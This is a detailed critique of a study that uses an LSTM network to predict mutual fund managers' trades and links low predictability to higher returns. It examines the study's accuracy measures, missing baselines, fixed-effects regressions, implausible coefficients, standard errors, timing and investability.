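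Most of the researchers' wording suggests they mean ordinary accuracy. They write that the baseline predicts decisions "at 52% accuracy", and their appendix defines prediction precision as the fraction of correct predictions. They also use that term for individual positions, where class-weighted precision would make little sense. However, the chart comparing the network with the baseline is labeled "Weighted Average Precision", and a summary table describes the score as a weighted average of correct predictions without giving the weights. The weights could be class frequencies or the dollar values of the positions.

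The 71% is more likely to mean accuracy than precision, but the wording is ambiguous. Reuter ran the December draft through an AI reviewing tool, which flagged that the draft treated the two terms as interchangeable, and the February version still does. With a table of predicted against actual trades, readers could answer both this question and the one about inaction.

### Baselines the study leaves out

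Even if the naive baseline's accuracy really is 52%, always predicting the same action is an easy rule to beat. A harder rule to beat would predict that the manager repeats last quarter's action in each stock. Managers often build up or sell down a large position over several quarters to avoid moving the price. If a manager who usually holds buys more of a stock for four quarters in a row, the naive baseline gets all four wrong, while the repeat rule gets the last three right. The network's inputs include past share counts, so it may have learned little more than this rule. For funds that filed twice a year, the rule should copy the action from two quarters earlier, because carrying holdings forward creates artificial holds every other quarter.

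Izadifar and Rahmati show how well a simple rule can predict portfolios. They used Form 13F filings, in which institutions that manage more than $100 million in US shares list their holdings every quarter. For 99 randomly chosen institutions, they tried to predict how much of each portfolio would be in each S&P 500 stock the next quarter. Their score measures how well a model ranks an institution's ten largest positions. Mistakes near the top lower the score more, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

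| Method | Score, April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| NAVIS, the best neural network | 0.913 |
| Repeat last quarter's weights | 0.889 |
| Average of past weights, favouring recent quarters | 0.888 |
| Simple average of past weights | 0.846 |
| Four other neural networks | 0.58 to 0.70 |

Four of the five neural networks did worse than copying the previous portfolio. NAVIS did better, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between copying and a perfect score. Adding 23 numerical features describing the institutions and stocks hardly helped.

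Copying the previous quarter's portfolio has an advantage in this task because most holdings carry over from one quarter to the next. But copying doesn't predict whether a manager will buy or sell next, so the result can't show that a repeat rule would match the LSTM at predicting trade directions. It does show that a neural network's results can look respectable until someone compares them with those of a rule that needs no training.

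Logistic regression and boosted trees, two standard methods, would also be useful comparisons. Logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight and converts the weighted sums into probabilities. If it came close to 71%, the LSTM's memory cells and gates would be adding little accuracy. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They can pick up more complicated patterns, such as a manager selling after a price rise only when investors are withdrawing money. Either method could learn from all funds together instead of from about a dozen sequences per fund.

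Boosted trees are still hard to beat on some financial data. Chicago Booth reports on a study by Eghbal Rahimikia, Hao Ni and Weiguan Wang, who tested models that forecast stock returns. In their baseline comparison, boosted trees earned about 47% a year, and the best transformer they trained from scratch on financial data earned about 37%. Forecasting returns differs from forecasting managers' trades, but the result is a good reason to include boosted trees in the comparison.

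If a simpler method such as logistic regression matched the LSTM, Cohen and colleagues' argument about pay for work that can be reproduced cheaply would still hold. It might be stronger, since logistic regression costs less to run than a neural network. But there would be less reason to credit advances in AI, because investors could have used logistic regression decades ago.

### How well others predict holdings and trades

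The closest well-known work, *Asset Embeddings* (Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues, 2025), tries to fill in missing holdings. It represents each company by a list of numbers, called an embedding, estimated from the portfolios that hold its shares. Companies that appear in similar portfolios get similar numbers. The idea comes from language models, which learn about a word from the words around it. The paper treats a portfolio as a sentence and its stocks, in order of size, as the words.

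To test the method, the researchers trained their models on 90% of investors and hid each remaining investor's second-largest holding. The models had to use the other stocks in the portfolio to identify it. The hidden stock came from the same quarter as the others, so the models were not forecasting what the manager would do next.

The score compares the probability p that a model gave to the correct stock with a random guess among N candidates:

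score = 1 − (average of −ln p) / ln N

Random guessing scores 0% and certainty about the right answer scores 100%. The best transformer scored above 60%. With 2,000 candidates, a score of 60% means the model typically gave the correct stock a probability of about 5%, not that it identified six stocks in ten. A random guess would give the correct stock 0.05%, so this is a very good result, but it can't be compared directly with the 71%.

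Gabaix and colleagues also compared the transformer with many more alternatives, and it did best on only one of two tasks. On the hidden-holding task, six standard company characteristics scored below 20%, as did recommender systems, the kind of model that suggests films from a viewer's past ratings. Word2Vec, an older and simpler language method, scored 26% to 29%. The smallest transformer scored 35%, and larger ones did better. On the other task, explaining how highly the market values a company relative to its accounts, a recommender system beat transformers of every size.

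In *Financial Regulation and AI* (2025), Clayton and Coppola come closer to predicting trades. They want to help regulators anticipate fire sales, in which many investors have to sell the same assets at once. Their model, a graph transformer, treats investors and assets as points in a network, linked by holdings. It uses the same 3.6 million parameters for all investors and assets. Its predictions don't depend on the order the assets are listed in, so it avoids the LSTM's problem of stocks changing slots.

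When Clayton and Coppola hid some of the positions, the model's estimates correlated more than 90% with the true values. For future trades, they report an out-of-sample accuracy of nearly 30%. Performance remained high for active managers alone. A version trained on pre-2020 data also forecast the pattern of trades in the 2020 crash with what they call good accuracy.

This model has to predict how trades vary across investors and assets, while the LSTM only chooses among three labels, so the 30% does not make this model worse than the LSTM. But the drop from 90% to 30% shows how much harder it is to forecast a trade than to fill in a missing position. Cohen and colleagues also forecast trades, but they made the problem easier by predicting only the direction and scoring only stocks the fund had held for two years.

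## Which managers and which stocks are easier to predict

Some managers are much easier to predict than others. To find out what goes with the difference, Cohen and colleagues ran regressions, which estimate how much accuracy changes on average when another quantity changes by one unit. Each regression tests a single characteristic of a manager, a fund or a stock. For managers and funds, the equation is

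accuracy = constant + b × characteristic + fund effect + quarter effect + error

Economists call the fund and quarter effects fixed effects. A fund's effect accounts for everything permanent about it, such as a habit of buying small oil companies, and a quarter's effect accounts for anything that hits all funds at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The coefficient b then measures whether a fund becomes easier or harder to predict when its own characteristic changes.

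### Comparing a fund with itself

Suppose fund A has three managers and an accuracy of 80%, which falls to 79% when it adds a fourth. Fund B has eight managers and an accuracy of 60%, which rises to 61% when one of them leaves. Across the two funds, accuracy seems to fall by almost 5 points with each extra manager. Within each fund it falls by only 1 point, which is the effect a regression with fund effects would estimate. The rest of the gap may have nothing to do with team size, since fund B might invest in a more volatile part of the market.

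The method does not by itself separate the effects of things that change at the same time. If fund B lost its manager in the year it closed to new investors, a regression on team size alone would include the effect of the closure in its estimate for team size. A fund that always has three managers adds nothing to that estimate.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*, recommend describing findings from these regressions as changes within a unit, such as a fund, over time. Cohen and colleagues often describe theirs as differences between funds, for example that larger funds are harder to predict than smaller ones, but their regressions don't test those differences.

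Most of the variation in accuracy seems to come from differences between funds. Six of the regressions use the same 53,878 accuracy scores, and each explains 67.3% of the variation, whichever characteristic it includes. So no single characteristic can add much, and the fund and quarter effects must account for nearly all of the explained variation. Average accuracy was fairly stable over time, which suggests that the fund effects matter more. Some funds are persistently easier to predict than others, and the regressions control for those differences.

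Reuter suggested replacing the fund effects with one effect for each style in each quarter. The regressions would then compare different funds of the same style in the same quarter, which is closer to the choice an investor faces.

### Managers and funds

The table multiplies each coefficient by one standard deviation of the characteristic, a common way of turning coefficients into sizes.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | One standard deviation | Change in accuracy, in points |
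|---|---|---|---|
| Fund age | +0.0013 | 25.57 quarters | +3.3 |
| Longest tenure on the team | +0.0007 | 28.16 quarters | +2.0 |
| Average tenure | +0.0006 | 19.17 quarters | +1.2 |
| Styles per manager | +0.0023 | 2.06 | +0.5 |
| Funds per manager | +0.0007 | 4.35 | +0.3 |
| Management fee | −0.0078 | 0.29 percentage points | −0.2 |
| Managers on the team | −0.0014 | 2.81 | −0.4 |
| Funds in the same category | −0.0001 | 79.83 | −0.8 |
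| Portfolio turnover | −0.0149 | 85% of the portfolio a year | −1.3 |
| Other funds at the same company | −0.0023 | 6.82 | −1.6 |
| Managers' own money in the fund | −0.0003 per $10,000 | $750,800 | −2.3 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that managers who have their own money in a fund make more active decisions, while long-serving managers develop stable habits. Managers who run several funds may standardise their methods to save time. Larger teams bring more varied opinions, and competition may push managers to react to rivals. The direction of the results for ownership, tenure, team size, competition and fund size also matches their theory that effort makes trading less predictable.

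The ownership result covers only 16,208 of the 53,878 scores. The tenure results compare veterans with longer-serving veterans, since the sample has no newcomers.

Funds are 5.8 points more predictable when they restrict withdrawals, for example through redemption fees or minimum holding periods. That is larger than anything in the table, but only roughly 300 observations, fewer than 1%, have such restrictions, and the estimate depends on the few funds that introduced or dropped them. Funds are 0.6 points less predictable when they are open to new investors than when they are closed.

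Accuracy falls when more money flows into a fund. The study concludes that large inflows and large outflows both make a fund harder to predict, but it uses net flow, which is negative when investors withdraw more than they add. Taken literally, the coefficient means that net withdrawals make a fund easier to predict. Testing the study's conclusion would require measuring the size of the flow regardless of its direction.

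The researchers also infer too much from the results on fees when they conclude that only the fee for active management matters. Higher management fees go with lower accuracy, while the total expense ratio has no statistically significant effect. But the coefficients are −0.0078 for management fees and −0.0046 for the expense ratio, with standard errors of about 0.003 each, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

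### How large the effects are

Even at face value, the effects are modest. A one-standard-deviation increase lowers accuracy by about 2 points for manager ownership and raises it by about 2 for the longest tenure among a fund's managers, while accuracy has a standard deviation of 14 points. Reuter objected that even these figures are too large because they use the standard deviation across all funds and quarters, most of which may come from differences between funds. A single fund's managers rarely raise their average stake by $750,000.

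Mummolo and Peterson show how much this can matter, using a study of local newspapers and voters' knowledge of their member of Congress. The study measured how well newspaper coverage fit each district. That measure had a standard deviation of 0.286 overall, but 0.068 after removing fixed differences between politicians and years. The original study described a 28-point effect for a change from the lowest value to the highest, while a typical change for one politician gave an effect of 1.9 points.

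The same problem is common in finance. *Economic Magnitudes Within Reason* (Liu and Winegar, 2023) checked 14 published papers and found that 7 overstated an effect by more than 50%. For common company measures, the overall standard deviation was often two to three times the standard deviation within a company. If that ratio held for manager ownership, the 2.3 points would shrink to about 1 point. Cohen and colleagues don't report the within-fund figures, so nobody outside the team can do the proper calculation.

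For fund size and flows, the printed coefficients make no sense at all:

fund size: −2.1384 × 1,391.91 = −2,976

fund flows: −4.5290 × 108.74 = −492

Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot fall by 2,976. Reuter pointed this out in December 2025 and asked the authors to state any rescaling, but the February paper has the same coefficients. Perhaps the regressions used different units. If both coefficients were a million times too large, a one-standard-deviation increase in fund size would lower accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and the same increase in flows would lower it by 0.05. The appendix defines flows as a share of the fund's assets, but that doesn't explain the flow coefficient, because an inflow of 10% would then cut accuracy by 45 percentage points.

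The signs are on firmer ground, though not equally. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be at least 2. Ownership and turnover have t-statistics near 10. Those for flows, management fees and team size are between 2.2 and 2.7, and they are probably too high. Networks trained for neighbouring quarters share most of their data, so a fund's scores are not independent. For most of the fund characteristics, the authors adjusted the standard errors for links between funds in the same quarter but not for links between one fund's quarters. (For the manager characteristics, the text and the table disagree about which adjustment they made.)

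### Tenure, age and trading less

Fund age has by far the highest t-statistic, 61, but it may be the least reliable result. A fund's age is the current quarter minus the quarter in which it started. The quarter and fund effects together already account for age, so the software should have dropped it. Possibly the age data contain gaps, or the authors used year effects, as they write in the text, instead of the quarter effects named in the table.

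Tenure has a related problem. While a team stays the same, its tenure rises by one quarter every quarter, as the fund's age does. Only changes in the team can separate tenure from the passage of time, and a change of manager often brings other changes with it. Tenure and fund age never appear in the same regression, so the tenure result could reflect the fund's age rather than the manager's experience. The definition of tenure is also unclear. The longest tenure on a team averages 61 quarters, but the average fund is only 57 quarters old, so some of that tenure must predate the fund, unless the data are wrong.

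Reuter objected more broadly that fund size and team structure are not random. A fund company may add managers because a fund has grown or because its strategy has become more complicated. Either could make the trades harder to predict even if the extra managers had no effect.

Differences in how often managers trade could explain several of these results. If the network predicts holds better than trades, anything that makes a manager trade more will lower its accuracy. Higher turnover means more trading by definition, inflows can turn dozens of holds into purchases, and restrictions on withdrawals may reduce forced selling. A manager who trades more would then look less predictable without being any more original. Cohen and colleagues could check this by running the same regressions on the naive baseline's accuracy, or on holds and trades separately.

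### Stocks

In stock-level regressions, Cohen and colleagues report that a fund's small positions are easier to predict than its top holdings. Trades are also easier to predict in value stocks and in companies with high free cash flow (the cash left after investment), high payouts to shareholders or a lot of debt. They are harder to predict in companies that spend heavily on research and development or beat analysts' earnings forecasts, and in stocks that many funds hold.

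The authors think managers apply simpler rules to small positions because these matter less to the fund's return. They also suggest that stable, mature companies give managers fewer reasons to change course, but the evidence for this second explanation is mixed. Stocks with more volatile returns were slightly easier to predict, not harder, though the result is weak. Companies with low sales relative to their assets also appeared easier to predict, but this probably depends on bad data, since the highest ratio of sales to assets in the sample is about 460,000 and the median is 0.69.

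Position size has the most striking coefficient, though it is doubtful that the outcome in this regression is accuracy. If it is, accuracy rises by 0.0020 for each step down the ranking, which would make the 100th-largest holding about 20 percentage points easier to predict than the largest.

A regression's constant makes it possible to check. In the statistics program Stata, the constant is the average of the fixed effects, as Gould explains in *Interpreting the intercept in the fixed-effects model*. Adding the coefficient times the characteristic's average therefore gives the average outcome. If Cohen and colleagues' software follows the same convention, the results are:

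| Characteristic | Calculation | Implied average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Position rank | −0.3202 + 0.0020 × 43.70 | −0.23 |
| Number of funds holding the stock | −0.2563 − 0.0002 × 55.89 | −0.27 |
| Debt relative to market value | 0.1305 + 0.0083 × 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Past one-month return | 0.1354 − 0.0239 × 0.02 | 0.13 |

The outcome is the fraction of correct predictions, so it can't be negative. An average of 0.13 is possible, but it would mean the network predicted 13% of positions correctly, not 71%. The fund-level regressions have a milder version of the problem. The same calculation gives an average accuracy of 65% in the regression on team size and 75% in the one on fund age, although both use the same scores.

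The position-rank regression also includes the roughly 524,000 unexplained extra observations. If these are placeholders or stocks the fund did not own, they would rank at the bottom and count as holds that are easy to predict. That alone could make small positions look more predictable.

Perhaps the authors rescaled accuracy before running these regressions, for instance by subtracting a benchmark. The signs would still hold for the rescaled measure, but we couldn't interpret the 20 points or any other stock-level effect size without knowing the scale. If the outcome is something else, such as the trade direction itself (−1 for a sale, 0 for a hold and +1 for a buy), we couldn't learn anything about predictability even from the signs.

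Even if the signs are right, they may reflect differences between funds rather than between stocks. The text mentions fixed effects for companies and quarters, but the tables list only quarters, and neither mentions fund effects. A fund with 40 stocks has no 80th-largest holding, so the lowest ranks come entirely from funds that hold many stocks. If those funds are easier to predict across all their holdings, small positions will look easier to predict even if managers treat them like large ones. Adding a fixed effect for each fund in each quarter would compare large and small positions within the same portfolio.

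## Testing whether hard-to-predict managers earn more

Cohen and colleagues compared the accuracy of the network's predictions with returns in four ways. They ranked funds by accuracy, split each fund's positions into those the network predicted incorrectly and those it predicted correctly, ranked stocks, and ran regressions. In all four, lower predictability was associated with higher returns.

| Comparison | Hard to predict | Easy to predict | Gap in points | t-statistic |
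|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds: return above peers over four quarters | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 | 3.05 |
| Positions within each fund: return per year | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 | 12.41 |
| Stocks across all funds: return per year | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 | 5.74 |

The regressions estimate how returns vary with prediction accuracy, rather than comparing two groups. When the AI's accuracy for a fund is one standard deviation (14 points) higher, the fund earns about 0.14 points less over four quarters.

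### Ranking the funds

Each quarter, Cohen and colleagues ranked the funds by prediction accuracy and divided them into quintiles, from Q1 (least predictable) to Q5 (most predictable). They averaged the peer-adjusted returns in each quintile. This method, called sorting, doesn't assume that returns fall in a straight line as accuracy rises. A typical quintile has about a hundred funds, so much of the luck of individual funds also averages out.

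| Peer-adjusted return, % | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q1 − Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 quarter | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| After 2 quarters | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| After 3 quarters | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| After 4 quarters | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.42 | 0.79 |

Suppose the average fund in a category returns 8% in a year, turning $10,000 into $10,800. The same investment grows to $10,836 in a typical Q1 fund and $10,758 in a typical Q5 fund. The difference is $78, or $79 using the published gap, which comes from unrounded figures.

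After four quarters, Q2 has almost caught up with Q1, and the drop from Q4 to Q5 accounts for 0.48 of the 0.79-point gap between Q1 and Q5. The most predictable managers therefore differ more from the rest than the least predictable managers do.

The five returns in the bottom row average +0.10%, although the peer-adjusted returns of all funds in a category should average zero. The sampled funds therefore did slightly better than their categories, possibly because a fund needs a seven-year record to enter the sample. Q1 beat the other sampled funds by 0.26 points, and Q5 trailed them by 0.52.

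The t-statistics, here the average returns divided by their standard errors, are harder to interpret because four-quarter returns overlap. The return for January to December 2005 shares nine months with the return for April 2005 to March 2006, so the 113 quarters from early 1995 to early 2023 contain only about 28 non-overlapping years.

Cohen and colleagues don't say whether they corrected the fund ranking for this, but the published numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the gap in one quarter is unrelated to the gap in the next, and funds mostly stay in the same quintile. The correct standard error over n quarters is then n times the one-quarter figure, while a calculation that ignores the overlap gives only √n times that figure. Dividing each published gap by its t-statistic recovers the standard error they used:

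| Quarters | Standard error used | Expected if they ignored the overlap | Expected if they corrected for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The paper's standard errors are much closer to the uncorrected ones. With the corrected standard error, the t-statistic for the 0.79-point gap would be about 1.8, below the usual threshold of 2. The one-quarter gap involves no overlapping periods, and its t-statistic is 2.13, just above the threshold.

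### Beating peers and beating an index fund

Peer-adjusted returns cancel out any cost shared by the whole category. The average fund in the study charges 1.26% a year. CRSP reports returns after expenses, so fees have already reduced both the fund's return and its peers'. Suppose the stocks in an index return 10%. An index fund charging 0.1% returns 9.9%, and an active fund that earns the same 10% but charges 1.26% returns 8.74%. A Q1 fund that beats this active fund by 0.36 points returns 9.10%, still 0.8 points less than the index fund.

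Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *US Active/Passive Barometer Year-End 2025*, compared the average active fund with the average index fund in each Morningstar category. The table shows how far the active funds trailed, in percentage points a year, over the ten years to 2025. A minus sign means they were ahead.

| | Value | Blend | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
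| Mid-sized companies | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Small companies | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

An extra 0.36 points would not have been enough for the average active fund to match the average index fund in any of the six categories where active funds trailed. In large blend, a fund that beat the average active fund by that much would still have trailed the average index fund by about 1.2 points a year. The comparison is rough because the study covers earlier years and its peer averages may include some index funds.

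The average active fund has also done poorly in more recent results. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) found in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of active large-cap US funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Morningstar (2026) found that 36% of active US stock funds survived and beat their average index peer in the year to June 2026.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated alphas with three standard factor models. The three-factor model accounts for the market, the difference in return between small and large companies, and the difference between value and growth stocks. The four-factor model adds momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. The five-factor model leaves out momentum and adds the differences in return between more and less profitable companies and between companies that invest cautiously and aggressively.

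Across the three models, Q1's four-quarter alpha ranges from 0.31% to 0.37% and Q5's from −0.48% to −0.41%, with a gap of about 0.8 percentage points in each. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence of superior stock picking or market timing. But the alphas seem to be calculated from the same peer-adjusted returns as the fund ranking, rather than from returns above cash, as is usual. The table of alphas lists Q1's "excess return" as 0.365%, almost the same as its peer-adjusted return of 0.36%. A return above cash should be several percent. In the test of positions within funds, for example, it averages about 6%.

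This changes what the alphas mean, because in these models

alpha of (fund return − peer return) = fund's alpha − peers' alpha

If the average peer has an alpha of −1%, a Q1 fund with a published alpha of 0.37% has an alpha of −0.63% by the usual definition. Its manager beat the average peer but earned investors less than a passive portfolio with the same risk exposure.

In December 2025, Reuter suggested comparing alphas instead of style-adjusted returns, partly because of style drift. A manager who strays from the fund's official style may be harder to predict and may also earn a return that differs from the style's average. The published alphas should remove much of that effect, since the factors capture differences in exposure between the fund and its peers. Alphas calculated from ordinary returns above cash would do the same and also show whether Q1 funds beat a passive portfolio.

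### Splitting each fund's positions

Cohen and colleagues next asked whether the better returns come from the trades the network gets wrong. For each fund and quarter, they put the wrongly predicted stocks in one portfolio and the correctly predicted ones in another. The wrongly predicted stocks returned 7.98% a year and the correctly predicted ones 7.07%, with five-factor alphas of 0.62% and −0.46%, respectively. Because both portfolios belong to the same fund, its fees and general style can't explain the difference.

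The t-statistics suggest a mistake. The 7.98% average has a t-statistic of 61.59, while a similar average return of 8.71% in the stock ranking has a t-statistic of 3.85. The standard error of the first average is about 17 times smaller, although both tests cover US stocks and seem to span nearly the same years.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers treated every fund in every quarter as an independent observation. Stock funds tend to rise and fall together, so 500 funds in one bad quarter provide little more evidence about average returns than a single fund would. If the quarterly returns have a standard deviation of 7.5%, which is plausible for stock funds, the calculation for 53,878 supposedly independent observations is:

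quarterly standard error = 7.5 / √53,878 = 0.032

annual standard error = 4 × 0.032 = 0.13

t-statistic = 7.98 / 0.13 ≈ 61

This is almost exactly the published value. The text also notes that each fund in each quarter contributes one observation to each portfolio.

The t-statistic of 12.41 for the gap between the two portfolios has a smaller version of this problem. Subtracting one portfolio from the other removes most of the market's movement, but a surprise that affects many funds' wrongly predicted stocks at once will still make their gaps move together. With N funds per quarter and an average correlation of ρ between their gaps, the corrected t-statistic is roughly

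t / √(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The sample averages 477 funds per quarter. A correlation of 0.02 would reduce the 12.41 to 3.8, and one of 0.08 would reduce it to 2.0. Cohen and colleagues could avoid the problem by averaging the gap across funds in each quarter and using those 113 averages as their data.

This test uses the stock's return, whether the manager bought or sold. Suppose the network predicts a hold, the manager sells the whole position, and the stock then rises by 20%. That 20% counts toward the wrongly predicted portfolio's return, even though the fund's investors missed the gain because the manager sold. Reporting purchases and sales separately would show whether the surprising trades themselves benefited the fund's investors.

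The text also contradicts the table at one point. Cohen and colleagues write that the correctly predicted positions did better for nearly the whole period in a chart of cumulative returns. According to the table, the abstract and the conclusion, the incorrectly predicted positions did better. The chart's caption supports this, since it defines the growing gap as incorrect minus correct. Cohen and colleagues probably swapped the two terms in the text.

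### Ranking stocks across all funds

A stock can be easy to predict in one fund and hard in another, so Cohen and colleagues averaged the network's accuracy for each stock across all the funds that held it. Each quarter, they ranked the stocks by this average and formed five portfolios, with equal amounts in every stock. They multiplied the quarterly results by four to get annual figures. The t-statistics are in brackets.

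| % per year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q1 − Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 8.71 (3.85) | 7.88 (3.79) | 6.75 (3.17) | 5.77 (2.61) | 4.47 (1.73) | 4.24 (5.74) |
| Three-factor alpha | 2.69 (1.53) | 1.80 (1.12) | 0.53 (0.33) | −0.54 (0.33) | −1.74 (0.85) | 4.43 (6.08) |
| Four-factor alpha | 3.25 (1.78) | 2.52 (1.52) | 1.69 (1.03) | 0.39 (0.23) | −0.30 (0.15) | 3.56 (5.12) |
| Five-factor alpha | 1.75 (0.92) | 0.71 (0.41) | −0.45 (0.26) | −1.84 (1.03) | −2.11 (0.95) | 3.86 (4.96) |

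This is the strongest of the four results. Returns fall steadily from Q1 to Q5, and the gap between them, 424 basis points a year, shrinks only to 386 after adjusting for five factors. The gap is smallest, at 356, after adjusting for four factors, so momentum explains some of it.

All the gaps between Q1 and Q5 reach a t-statistic of 2, but none of the individual alphas does. Q1 and Q5 stocks rise and fall together, so subtracting one portfolio's return from the other's cancels their shared movements. The standard error of the average return is 2.3 points for Q1 and 2.6 for Q5. The standard error of the gap would be about 3.4 points if the two moved independently, but it is only 0.74. We can therefore be fairly confident that hard-to-predict stocks beat easy-to-predict ones, but much less confident that they beat the market after accounting for risk. More than half of the five-factor gap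 comes from Q5's negative alpha.

Cohen said in Singapore that the results hold across decades. The paper reports that the cumulative gap between Q1 and Q5 rises steadily over the whole period, which supports his claim for this test. According to the introduction, the returns may be even larger in recent years, but no table splits the sample by period.

The ranking probably gives too much weight to stocks that few funds hold. If only one fund holds a stock, the prediction accuracy for that stock is either 0% or 100%, which puts it at one end of the ranking. With 50 holders whose trades are unrelated, the accuracy would usually be within 13 points of the 71% average. The description could also mean that the researchers averaged each holder's overall accuracy, but stocks with few holders would still reach the extremes more easily. These stocks tend to be small companies, and equal weighting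 gives them the same influence on the result as the largest ones.

The chart captions incorrectly describe Q1 as the stocks whose returns fund managers predicted least accurately. The ranking uses the network's predictions of managers' trades, and the study did not measure how well managers forecast returns.

### Adding active share to the comparison

A manager whose portfolio looks nothing like the benchmark might be both harder to predict and better at picking stocks. To separate accuracy from this, Cohen and colleagues ran regressions that include active share, the fraction of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark index:

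peer-adjusted return over four quarters = constant + b × accuracy + c × active share + error

The researchers used the Fama-MacBeth method, which runs this regression across funds in each quarter and averages the coefficients. The t-statistic depends on how much the coefficients vary between quarters, so hundreds of funds in one quarter don't count as hundreds of independent observations. They also applied the Newey-West correction, which can account for the overlap between four-quarter returns. These precautions make the regressions more reliable than the fund ranking.

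| Other variables included | Coefficient on accuracy | t-statistic (absolute value) | Variation in returns explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | 2.06 | 0.5% |
| Active share | −1.01 | 2.38 | 0.9% |
| Active share and past returns | −1.03 | 2.70 | 10.6% |

The coefficient on accuracy gets slightly larger when the regression includes active share, so active share doesn't explain the link between accuracy and performance. Funds with a higher active share also did better. If active share is measured from 0 to 100, as seems likely from the size of the coefficient, a fund with 20 points more active share earned about 0.08 percentage points more.

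Prediction accuracy is still a poor guide to an individual fund's returns. On its own, it explains about half a percent of the variation in returns. Adding other variables raises the share explained to 10.6%, but most of that increase comes from past returns. The regressions do not include fees, fund size, turnover or investor flows, all of which could affect both accuracy and returns.

The coefficients also imply a smaller gap than the one in the fund ranking. If the accuracy scores roughly follow a bell curve, the average scores in Q1 and Q5 are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, or 39 points. Multiplying 0.39 by the coefficient of 1.03 gives a gap of 0.40 points, about half of the published 0.79. The test of positions implies a similar gap. If Q1 funds have 39 points more of their portfolio in wrongly predicted stocks, and these stocks return 0.91 points more a year, Q1 funds should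 earn about 0.36 points more a year.

The regression assumes a straight-line relationship, but most of the drop in the fund ranking occurs between Q4 and Q5, which may explain part of the mismatch. The regressions also use only 40,585 observations. Still, 0.4 points may be a better estimate of the gap than 0.79.

### Whether the returns came after the trades

A one-period timing error can make a result like this look much better than it is. According to Swedroe, in *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds*, a 2023 paper reported that machine learning could choose funds with alphas of 2.4% a year after all costs. Researchers who checked the code found that it updated each fund's weight with the next period's return instead of the current one. Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*, acknowledge that correcting this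 removes the significant alpha from buying the chosen funds. The gap between the best and worst funds remained, and they report that a refined method restores the alpha.

For the fund ranking, Cohen and colleagues clearly intended to measure later returns, since they refer to "future performance" and to a gap that appears in the first quarter "following trading". But their formula dates a trade by the quarter before it happens, so the label for quarter t describes the change in shares from the end of t to the end of t + 1. If the returns also start at the end of t, the first quarter of returns covers the same three months as the trades. In that case we should discard the first quarter's 0.23 points, which leaves 0.56.

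The paper also doesn't make clear how its scores are dated. The charts of accuracy start in the first quarter of 1995, which is the first test quarter for data that begin in 1990. But the summary table contains no fund younger than 28 quarters, which suggests that each score is dated to the end of its 28-quarter window. The earliest such date would be the end of 1996. If the researchers instead dated some scores to the start of the two-year test period, the four quarters of "future" returns could fall entirely within that period. The code would show which dates they used.

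Cohen and colleagues never state that the returns on positions within funds come from a later quarter than the trades. If they come from the same quarter, the returns may have caused the surprising trades. Suppose the network predicts a hold, but a takeover bid lifts the stock by 30% in May and the manager sells in June. The position then enters the wrongly predicted portfolio with a 30% gain. Surprise sales after bad news would have the opposite effect, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

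The stock ranking has the clearest timing because, according to the text, Q1 stocks outperform in the "coming quarter". Unless the code has an error, those returns come after the trades.

### Whether an investor could have used the rankings

Even if all the returns came later, an investor would have needed the rankings in time to act on them. Because of the disclosure delay, an outsider might not have been able to score trades from April to June until late August, two months into the next quarter.

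An investor who waited until the end of September to buy Q1 funds would miss their first-quarter gain of 0.14 points. Over the next three quarters, these funds gained another 0.22 points on their peers, or $22 on $10,000, before any sales charges or taxes from switching funds. The investor also could not earn the full gap between Q1 and Q5, because that would require selling Q5 funds short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Ordinary mutual funds can't be sold this way.

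The ranking may be more useful for deciding which funds to avoid. In a TUM School of Management (2026) interview, finance researcher Weigert said that machine-learning models of fund performance were especially good at identifying future underperformers. The ranking fits that pattern, since Q5 trails its peers by slightly more than Q1 beats them.

Investors can sell many stocks short, so the stock ranking looks easier to use. The gap is 106 basis points a quarter, but after a 60-day delay only about a third of the quarter remains. If the gap builds evenly, this leaves about 35 basis points. It may continue into later quarters, as it does for funds, but Cohen and colleagues don't report that for stocks.

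Trading costs could eliminate the rest of the gap. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, warns in its notes on a different machine-learning strategy that an assumed cost of 0.3% for buying and later selling a stock may be too low. It adds that equal weighting probably concentrates a portfolio in stocks that are expensive to trade and borrow. If an investor replaced both the Q1 and Q5 portfolios every quarter at 0.3% each, the cost would be 60 basis points a quarter, which is more than half of the full gap and more than the 35 basis points left after the delay. The actual cost depends on how often stocks change quintile, which the study doesn't report.

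A more realistic test would start with the changes that Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz made to similar strategies. CXO Advisory's *Realistic Machine Learning Stock Portfolio Performance* (2025) reports that they left out the smallest companies, deducted trading costs, and used only factors that researchers had already published at the time. The last change matters here too, because no investor in the 1990s could have produced the study's rankings for those years. The LSTM dates only from 1997, and the network uses profitability and investment, two factors that economists added to the standard factor model only in 2015.

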